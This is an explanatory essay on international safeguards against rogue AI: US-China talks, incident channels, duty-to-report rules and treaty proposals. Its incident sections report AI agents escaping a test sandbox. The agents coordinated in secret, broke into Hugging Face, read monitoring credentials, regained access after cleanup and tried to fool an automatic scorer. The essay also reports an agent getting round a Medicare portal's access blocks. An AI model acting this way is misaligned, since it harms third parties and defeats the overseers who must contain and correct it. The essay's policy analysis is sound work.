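# Shared international safeguards against a rogue AI, and why states find it hard to trust them

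## What a rogue AI is and what a shared safeguard would have to do

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and resists or escapes correction. A safeguard against a rogue AI is any arrangement that detects, contains or stops such a system, or limits the harm it does. Companies that build AI systems have their own safeguards, and so do some governments. A shared international safeguard is one that two or more states set up together to respond to a system that does harm across borders.

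An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. Training and running a model take compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Developers increasingly run models as agents, programs that work through a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser. One model can run as thousands of agents at once.

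Governments have no agreed definition of the danger. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines "loss of control" as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The study found no consensus on which model abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs would be best, and it recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition.

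A rogue AI differs from an AI that people misuse because nobody can call it off. When a thief directs an agent to steal passwords, the agent is doing what it was told, and the remedy is to catch the thief. In a deliberate attack by a state, officials choose the target and can stop the operation, so a rival can threaten them, bargain with them or punish them. These cases can be hard to tell apart, though. An AI system that a state launches as a weapon may go on to attack targets its operators never chose, and a government that did order an attack has reason to claim it was an accident.

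### Why one state's safeguards may not be enough

A government can order a company on its own territory to switch a model off, but the order has no force over a copy in another country. A copy may get there because someone stole it or because the developer published the weights for anyone to use. Somani and colleagues list autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, among the warning signs researchers have identified in advanced models. Published weights also make detection harder, since people can alter a model and run it where its developer cannot see it.

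In the opinion article *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) contrasts this with nuclear arsenals, which belong to a handful of states, sit in known places and are controlled through chains of command. Yang argues that most AI risk has none of these features. The article's example is OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models. Chinese models accounted for a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 and a majority by September, and their users include American companies. This popularity is weak evidence of danger, but it shows that the people who make a model and the people who run it often live under different governments.

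Because networks cross borders, an agent in one country can reach a server in another within seconds, sometimes through services in a third. The people who notice the damage may have no authority over the machine causing it, and the government that does may not know that anything is wrong.

National safeguards are still useful. If a model runs in one country and its developer can still control it, that country can stop it without other countries' help. Two incidents in 2026 were of this easier kind, but the victims still learned the cause late.

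### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says it ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a sandbox, an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. It had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and an internal research model both took part in what followed, though the research model did most of it.

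The signs had begun weeks earlier, in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on a shared internal software store. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took the software store offline, after agents had taken it over and their traffic had knocked it out of service. The company blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents found another way out to the internet.

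The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on six days the three outside investigators spent at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are estimates. The records were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

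The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had touched its data.

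The search that traced the agents to OpenAI began only on 19 July, when an alarm inside the company flagged activity in its own systems. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. The agents' source was discovered nine days after they entered Hugging Face's live systems, and OpenAI made the link public on 21 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

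OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had locked the weights of the whole family of internal models and reported that they were all shut down. On 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too.

The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, even though they had access to the agents' reasoning. OpenAI describes an attempt to find the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' written reasoning, conclude that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Neither account describes a bid for permanent escape.

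### The Australian Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The second breach came to light after the first, though it happened earlier. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. It used a portal where academics get aggregate statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of the information, the agent got round the blocks and opened non-public files as well as public ones, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, which reports on a government press conference. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

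OpenAI notified the Australian government of the breach on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* put the delay at 84 days. (It was 83 in Canberra, where the breach happened early on 19 June.) OpenAI had discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of old runs prompted by the Hugging Face affair. The breach therefore went unnoticed for about 54 days, and OpenAI knew about it for another 30 before telling the government.

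There were further delays after OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox that takes security tips from the public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the mailbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of it until nine days after the email.

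Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that the company would now notify the parties to a breach at once, though it can do so only for breaches it finds.

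Anthropic and Meta both said after the July attack that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The press called these agents rogue, but they only partly fit the definition above. They got around controls that people had set, and in July they did so again after OpenAI had closed their first route. However, neither case was a lasting loss of control. In July OpenAI still held the weights and could shut the models down, which it did. In the Medicare case it found no sign that the agent had set up continuing access. The July agents also ran without the protections of OpenAI's public products. According to the company's later measurement, those protections can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The two cases are therefore poor evidence about whether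 anyone could stop a system that had spread to other countries or that worked to keep itself running.

These incidents are much better evidence about how victims find out what happened. In July, the victim saw the harm, but the developer had the information that explained it, and connecting the two took both companies' records. Both were American firms willing to talk to each other. In the Medicare case, the victim saw nothing, and a foreign government depended on an email from the company whose agent was responsible.

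### The tasks of a safeguard

A response to a rogue AI involves six tasks, which come up in roughly this order: detect, warn, attribute, contain, counter and recover.

Detection means noticing that an AI system is acting outside control. Somani and colleagues found that it rests mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders, and that models may behave differently under test than in use. When the alarm went off on 27 June, the tool had worked and the staff understood much of what they saw, but they judged it harmless enough to let the run continue. A detector is also of little use without a rule about what must happen when it goes off, and the RAND team found no clear threshold anywhere at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

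Warning means telling the people who may be harmed and the people who can prevent the harm. The warning has to go to an address that is staffed, and the Medicare mailbox was not. Governments may need an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of a serious AI incident, such as the one the United States proposed to China in September 2026.

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an attack, and whether anyone intended it. It comes third in the sequence because other decisions depend on it, above all whether a government treats the event as an accident or an act of war. In practice it often comes later. Hugging Face shut the intruders out a week before OpenAI identified them as its own agents, and a state whose power grid was failing would also be unlikely to wait for attribution before responding.

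Containing a rogue AI means keeping it from spreading or doing more damage, for instance by cutting network connections, cancelling passwords or switching off the machines it runs on. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and similar tools, though essential, may not be enough.

Countering means finding and disabling active copies that containment missed, perhaps on machines whose owners do not know about them or do not cooperate. OpenAI did a little of this in the July incident, inside one company, when it tracked down the last version of its internal model. No one has had to do it across borders against a system that was evading the search.

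Recovery means repairing damaged systems and removing whatever the AI left behind. A failed recovery can start the trouble again. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model came across keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI ended up rebuilding much of the affected infrastructure.

### Who holds the controls

These tasks can be controlled at three levels. The first is the developer or the operator of a data centre, who has the logs, the weights and the off switch. The second is national authorities, which can compel firms on their own territory and draw on police and intelligence services. The third is a joint body of several states, which has whatever access and authority its members grant it. The table sets the six tasks against the three levels. The sorting is editorial and does not come from any of the works named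 above. The last column describes what a joint body could do, not what any existing body does.

| Task | Developer or data centre | National authority | Joint body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitors its own models and machines | Inspects firms, watches national networks | Pools signs from several countries |
| Warn | Notifies victims and its government | Alerts domestic operators and other states | Passes alerts to all members |
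| Attribute | Supplies logs and transcripts | Investigates, adds intelligence | Compares evidence from both sides |
| Contain | Shuts down models, locks weights | Orders shutdown or disconnection at home | Triggers or authorises a halt, if members agree |
| Counter | Hunts for copies on its own systems | Defends national networks | Directs a common defence |
| Recover | Rebuilds systems, replaces keys | Restores public services | Coordinates help, publishes findings |

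The developer, on the left of the table, can act fastest, within minutes, and understands the model best. But its controls have just failed, and it may prefer to keep the failure quiet. Further right, more of the affected countries have a say, but more people have to agree before anything happens.

Fail-safes and counter-AIs recur in proposals for shared safeguards. A fail-safe is a mechanism that puts a system into a safe state, usually off or disconnected, when something goes wrong. A counter-AI is an AI system built to find, block or disable another AI system. It might keep pace with a fast-acting rogue AI, but using it would mean deploying a second powerful system.

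Separate control means that different parties hold the safeguards, so that no single state, firm or intruder can operate or disable all of them. The July incident shows the engineering reason for this. Agents inside OpenAI's own systems were able to read 956 stored secrets, which Axios reported included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials may be able to disable the monitoring. OpenAI concluded that controls should overlap and be independent. States also have a political reason to want separate control, since few would accept a rival being able to shut down their AI systems alone.

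The last of the four is verification, which means checking by technical or human means that a party is doing what it promised. Without it, a state that gives up some control over its own systems has only its rivals' word that they have done the same.

Proposals for dealing with a rogue AI across borders take four broad approaches. In the most modest, states share warnings, but all controls stay with national governments. In the second, a treaty sets up a common body with its own powers over dangerous AI. In the third, several states each have the power to halt AI systems, so that a response does not depend on any one of them. In the fourth, there are no shared safeguards, and each state relies on its own defences.

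## Sharing warnings while each state keeps its own controls

In the least demanding design for shared safeguards, governments warn each other of serious AI incidents and compare methods for testing models. Each government keeps its own power to order shutdowns, cut connections and question companies, and no foreign official can inspect its systems or switch them off.

The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches support sharing warnings but leaving controls with each state. In both, somebody already had the power to act but lacked information, so a prompt message would have helped a good deal and a shared off switch would have added little.

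Sending a warning can also be in a government's own interest. Suppose AI agents that escaped from an American company are disrupting China's power grid. Washington would want Beijing to know that it had not ordered an attack, because Beijing might otherwise retaliate. Beijing would want to hear this, and could check the message against what its own engineers were seeing, so neither would need to trust the other much. A false warning can mislead people, but a shared off switch requires much more trust because it can shut systems down directly. Each state has to believe that the others will not use the switch against its industry or let an intruder get hold of it.

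Two governments can also set up a warning line without a treaty, which matters because a treaty is unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Setting up a line would also help with any stronger arrangement later, which would need the same agreed definitions and known contacts.

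Comparing test methods helps states interpret each other's warnings. If American and Chinese evaluators measure a model's hacking ability in different ways, the other side learns little from a warning that a model is dangerous. Sharing methods also reveals less than sharing results. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Chan thinks cooperation might start with technical information that isn't sensitive, though he warns that distrust could delay even that.

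### The US-China talks, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have been moving towards this design for three years, with long gaps. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai traces the talks to a meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but published no joint text. In separate summaries, the United States raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

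Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence in developing military AI. The commitment on human control does not cover cyberattacks or AI systems that might advise the person deciding, and it included no way to verify compliance.

The talks resumed under Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American account emphasized non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as promising a "protocol" to keep models away from them. Such a protocol would address theft and misuse, which are different problems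 from a rogue AI.

Days before Xi came to Washington for the summit of 23 to 25 September, the United States proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel. Each government announced them in its own words, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

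| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their standing | The countries "established" the dialogue | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
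| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The US and Chinese texts match closely in substance but use different terms. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's term for AI, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry "respects the US side's wording", but it kept "artificial intelligence" in its own text. The difference would matter if somebody later argued that an incident involving an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

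The governments differ more over where the talks should lead. Kratsios ruled out global governance, while a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue a step towards it and wanted the United Nations at its centre, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. According to the same article, Bessent suggested that the talks could cover what to do about AI agents that nobody can control. This is the closest that officials have come in public to discussing a rogue AI.

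Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The agenda was largely American, and EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary did not list these areas of work.

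Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips. China's summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The White House had not yet released a summary when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* in the days after the meeting.

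The most specific news from Shenzhen came on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC in an interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point he described a rule for "any military decisions", and at another a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a human. The second rule is narrower, so an army could follow it and still let machines make thousands of smaller decisions.

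The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This describes Xi's position but does not record a joint commitment on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

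### What the governments have left open

Both governments have said in writing that they will hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also confirmed that their militaries would speed up work on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent's statements are the main evidence for the understanding on military AI. In November he was still describing the incident channel as something the two countries were building.

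Neither government has published a threshold for using it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give. The American proposal of September would require a threat to national security, which is a high bar. A Chinese version of the Hugging Face break-in might not meet it, at least in the first days, when nobody knew how far the agents had got.

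It is also unclear which government should report an incident. Bessent spoke of each government reporting on its own models. But if an American company lost control of a Chinese model, Washington would have the facts about the incident while the model's developers would be in China, so each government could reasonably expect the other to report it.

Yang writes that, by several accounts, the channel also lacks standing technical staff and is for now an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Two senior politicians can commit their governments, but they are not always available, and neither runs his country's cyber defences. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposes keeping them as heads of the dialogue and putting working groups under them. His proposal, which he drafted with OpenAI's Astra model, would bring in China's military and its security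 ministries because, according to the proposal, a dialogue of civilian regulators alone could not deal with some of the gravest risks.

The governments have not settled what happens after an alert either. They could require the receiving state to confirm that it has read the message, preserve evidence or delay retaliation. Without such a rule, each side can do what it likes with an alert.

### Proposals for military incidents

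Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made more detailed proposals shortly before the September summit. Both take part in an unofficial US-China dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their proposals.

Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and the victim would struggle to distinguish any of these from an attack that was ordered. Her rule would not prevent such failures, but under it neither military would deliberately give a machine the authority to start the most dangerous kinds of attack.

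Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise they could use the phrase for very different degrees of machine autonomy. That is a real danger given Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding.

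His third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. It is meant for a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, the other country's defensive AI classifies the response as an attack, and both sides retaliate before anyone knows what happened. A government could use the hotline to tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

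Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, and differences in how the two are organised would complicate them. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, along with nuclear weapons and missiles, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it. An American desk officer for Jiang's hotline would therefore need a mandate covering all of those agencies.

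### A hotline or a duty to report

Commentators have compared the new channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set up that line in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. The line began as a pair of teleprinters, though many people picture it as a red telephone.

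When a leader decided to send a message, operators typed it in the sender's language. It printed out in the other capital, where staff translated it and took it to the head of government, who chose whether to answer. The 1963 agreement obliged each side to keep the line working and to deliver messages promptly, but it didn't require either side to report anything.

The line proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft to help it, and Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow where they were going and why. The Soviet Union could see the aircraft and might have misread their purpose, which Johnson knew because he commanded them.

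A rogue AI does not fit this pattern well, because the government sending the message may know less than the victim. In 1971 the two powers added a commitment that is more useful here: to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Because this included unexplained incidents, a government had to report even if it did not yet know the cause.

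Yang considers the Cold War hotline the wrong template for most AI risk and would treat the danger more as health officials treat a pathogen. The model for that is the International Health Regulations of 2005, a set of binding rules that cover almost every country. They work roughly as follows:

1. Each country names an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour.
2. When a report of an urgent event comes in, national officials have 48 hours to assess it.
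3. They ask four things: whether the effect on health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether it could well lead to limits on travel or trade. Two yeses oblige the country to notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, a single case is enough.
4. The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It asks the country to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply.
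5. The WHO passes information to other governments, and its director-general can declare an international emergency and issue advice.

A country must share what it knows about an unusual event "irrespective of origin or source", so officials do not have to determine whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate before they report it. The same rule would suit AI incidents well, since it may take weeks to find out who or what caused one.

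The rules did not work as intended when Covid-19 appeared. Doctors in Wuhan had noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia by the last week of December 2019. Beijing had not notified the WHO, which learned of the cluster on 31 December from a local announcement and a disease-monitoring service. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, more than a week after laboratories in China first sequenced it. Officials confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, and the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January.

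Reporting was only part of the failure. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments had the warning and waited. States faced no penalty for reporting late, and they can be penalized for reporting promptly. After South African scientists quickly announced the Omicron variant of the virus in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days.

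Still, the unofficial route worked. The rules let the WHO act without waiting for a report from the country with the outbreak, and it was asking questions within a day of the first public news.

If AI agents from a company in one country broke into a port operator's network in another, a hotline would carry no warning until a leader heard of the break-in, judged it serious and chose to call. Under a duty to report, officials would apply a short test. The first three health questions carry over easily: is the harm serious, is the behaviour unexpected, and could it spread across borders? A fourth might be whether another government could mistake the incident for an attack. The answer to at least two of these would probably be yes, so the officials would have to report the break-in even if they thought it minor.

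The health rules are an imperfect model because the United States and China have no equivalent of the WHO for AI, and American policy is against creating one. A channel between the two countries could partly make up for this by giving each the right to question the other. If Chinese engineers saw strange traffic from American servers, Beijing could ask about it, and Washington would have to reply within a fixed time.

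### A sample alert

The alert below is an invented example. State A is warning State B about agents that have escaped from a company's test.

| Item | Sample entry | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Status | First alert, 14:20 UTC. Facts incomplete. Next update by 16:20. | Very little |
| Event | AI agents are running on rented servers outside their developer's control and breaking into port operators' networks. | That the developer's containment failed |
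| Intent | To our knowledge, no part of our government ordered or is directing this. | Little, but the sender will lose credibility if it is untrue |
| Places | Two ports in State B and servers in one other country. | How far State A can see into foreign networks |
| Signs | Network addresses, account names and fingerprints of files the agents leave behind. | How State A's monitoring works |
| Way in | A flaw in a remote-access program. No repair is available yet. | A weakness that State B could exploit elsewhere |
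| Abilities | The agents can find new software flaws and move between machines unaided. | How capable the developer's model is |
| Steps taken | The developer has shut down its own copies and cancelled its passwords. | Where State A's controls are and how fast they work |
| Request | Disconnect the affected systems, keep the logs and confirm receipt. | What State A cannot do by itself |
| Contact | A duty officer, a backup and an agreed code to prove the message is genuine. | Little, if the code changes often |

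The details that help defenders most also expose the most about the state sharing them. State B's engineers need to know the signs and the way in, or they would know that something was wrong but not where to look. But sharing those details would also tell State B's intelligence services about a software flaw that exists in State A's hospitals and power stations.

State A can reduce the damage by describing the defence and leaving out the attack. The advice "turn off remote access to these machines" protects a port nearly as well as a description of the flaw, although a skilled reader may be able to infer the flaw from the advice. The warning "expect it to return by another route" is more useful to a defender than a test score, and reveals less. No alert needs to contain the model's weights or working attack code. Once a repair exists, State A can send the details it left out.

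A first message could contain only the event, the intent, the known locations, the request and a contact. The sender would know most of this early, and none of it requires much secrecy. The sender could then pass on technical indicators through the two countries' cyber defence teams, whose staff can judge how much to release.

The line also needs protection, because an AI with stolen credentials, such as those the July agents found, might read, block or forge alerts. The two governments would need equipment separate from their ordinary networks, and staff who could recognise each other's voices.

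### If nobody reports in time

A hotline between states is no use if warnings reach it too late, and there is good reason to expect delays. The developer may not notice the incident, or may keep quiet about it. Officials who hear of it may want their superiors' approval before sending a warning. The warning may then go to someone who does not answer.

The last two have a precedent. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, attributes this to the structure of the Chinese state. She says nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. If she is right, a faster line would save little time, because most of the delay comes from waiting for the leadership to decide.

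Some of these delays have practical remedies. Each country could require developers to report serious incidents to their own government within hours, so that it learns of them early enough to warn the other. The leaders could authorise duty officers in advance to send and acknowledge a first alert. A short, fixed form would keep those officers from having to make foreign policy decisions. Regular drills would test whether someone was there to respond, which is why operators of the Washington-Moscow line have long sent test messages around the clock. The two governments could also promise not to punish each other for what a prompt alert reveals, so that the sender does not suffer as South Africa did.

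These measures help when a government is willing to warn its rival, but much less when it prefers to hide the incident, as it may well do if it expects nobody to trace the damage back to it. The right to send a query helps somewhat, because giving a false answer on record is riskier than staying silent, but it only works once the victim has noticed something and has an idea whom to ask.

How quickly a warning must arrive depends on its purpose. A warning meant to help contain agents that spread in minutes is nearly useless after a day. A warning meant to prevent retaliation only has to arrive before leaders decide to retaliate, which could be hours or days after the attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argues for a hotline on this ground. He writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure,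 it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Automated retaliation of the kind Jiang describes would remove the time for such assurances, so a hotline is much more useful if both militaries leave the decision to strike back to people.

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would also leave out every other country. In the Medicare case, an alert to Beijing would not have helped Australia. A warning system for rogue AI would have to reach any country where the agents might turn up, including countries that make no advanced models and take no part in the US-China talks.

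## A treaty and a common body with powers over dangerous AI

An alert is useful only while somebody can still act on it. If nobody had been able to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a warning would have informed the company but done little else. People who expect AI systems that can't be stopped want governments to agree in advance on what nobody may build, and to give a common body the power to enforce the agreement.

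*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, argues for a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely.) Governments have begun to test models before release and to restrict their export, but neither measure stops companies from trying to build ASI, so the essay concludes that only an international ban would be enough.

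A ban in one country would not delay dangerous AI for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China stopped too but other countries did not, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

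The case for a treaty depends largely on whether anyone will build an AI system that nobody can stop. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The researchers were giving opinions about a technology that did not exist, and they could not measure the risk. Scher and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

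### Bayer's treaty organisation

*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) makes the least demanding of the treaty proposals. It suggests a Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO) whose only goal would be to prevent a global catastrophe caused by AI.

Governments disagree about civil liberties, jobs and how far to restrain companies, so Bayer would leave these out of the treaty, along with any mention of human rights. Every government, whatever its politics, has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. Bayer compares the threat to an alien invasion, which might lead enemies to put aside their feuds. She also points to the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards, as evidence that international bodies cooperate better when they do not discuss values.

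The comparison with the IEEE is imperfect because everyone gains when equipment from different countries works together, but the leading country gives up more than the others under a limit on AI. Governments also may not make preventing catastrophe their top priority. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before a UN dialogue on AI governance, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

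GAITO would oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all mental tasks, and warn of danger. Its working groups would write basic safety requirements and update them as the technology changed. It would also have a crisis response mechanism for AI systems that misbehave, but Bayer mentions this in only one clause. She does not explain the details that would matter most in dealing with a rogue AI: who could activate the mechanism, whether it could order a shutdown, and how it would reach a system in a country that refused to help.

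Governments would have a prominent role and a veto over the basic ethical standards. Large technology companies, research institutes and civil society groups would also have seats. Bayer likens the companies to medieval lords, whose land and soldiers made them hard for a king to command. The companies already lobby governments, and she argues that formal seats would bring this lobbying into the open. The seats would also bring in the people who control the logs and off switches, but those people would help write their own rules. If each government had its own veto, a single reluctant government could keep the standards weak.

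### A registry of interfaces

Bayer argues that international bodies are effective only when they control something that others need. Her main example is ICANN, which manages the internet's domain name system. A website that loses its place in that system becomes hard to reach. She thinks AI has no bottleneck as effective as this, because people can copy or steal algorithms and data, and strict bans can drive an activity underground, as the US ban on alcohol did in the 1920s. She therefore proposes to create a bottleneck by law.

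She would place it at the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. A company that builds an app on someone else's AI model usually reaches the model through an API and identifies itself with a secret code called an access key. The scheme would work as follows:

1. GAITO keeps a central registry of high-capability APIs, meaning those that serve advanced AI.
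2. A company that wants to offer such an API signs a contract with GAITO, accepts its basic standards and agrees to enforce them on users.
3. Member states check compliance, for example through audits, licences or the terms of cloud computing contracts.
4. Companies or users that break the rules have their access keys suspended, or cannot get new ones.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already enforce terms of use on their API customers, so the scheme would build on existing practice. A shared registry might also stop customers who lose access to one provider from switching to another.

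The registry would do much less against a system that runs on stolen weights. Suppose an agent or a thief copies the agent's weights to rented servers abroad. The program and the weights are then on the same machine, so the copy can run without a public API, and there is no key to suspend. The copy still has to reach other computers to do harm, but it could use ordinary web pages and stolen passwords. The registry could block it only if every service it contacted refused unregistered AI systems and could tell them apart from human users.

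Bayer concedes that nothing physical prevents people from creating any number of APIs, that several narrow AI models linked together could do as much harm as an AGI, and that a superintelligent AI with no network connection could still act through people. She maintains that the registry would make malicious attacks much harder because publicly available models typically require a public API. That is true of models that companies host, but not of those whose weights anyone can download. The registry is also better suited to stopping misuse by customers than to stopping a rogue AI. In the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, OpenAI was running the agents itself, so suspending customers' keys would not have stopped them.

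### Three other designs

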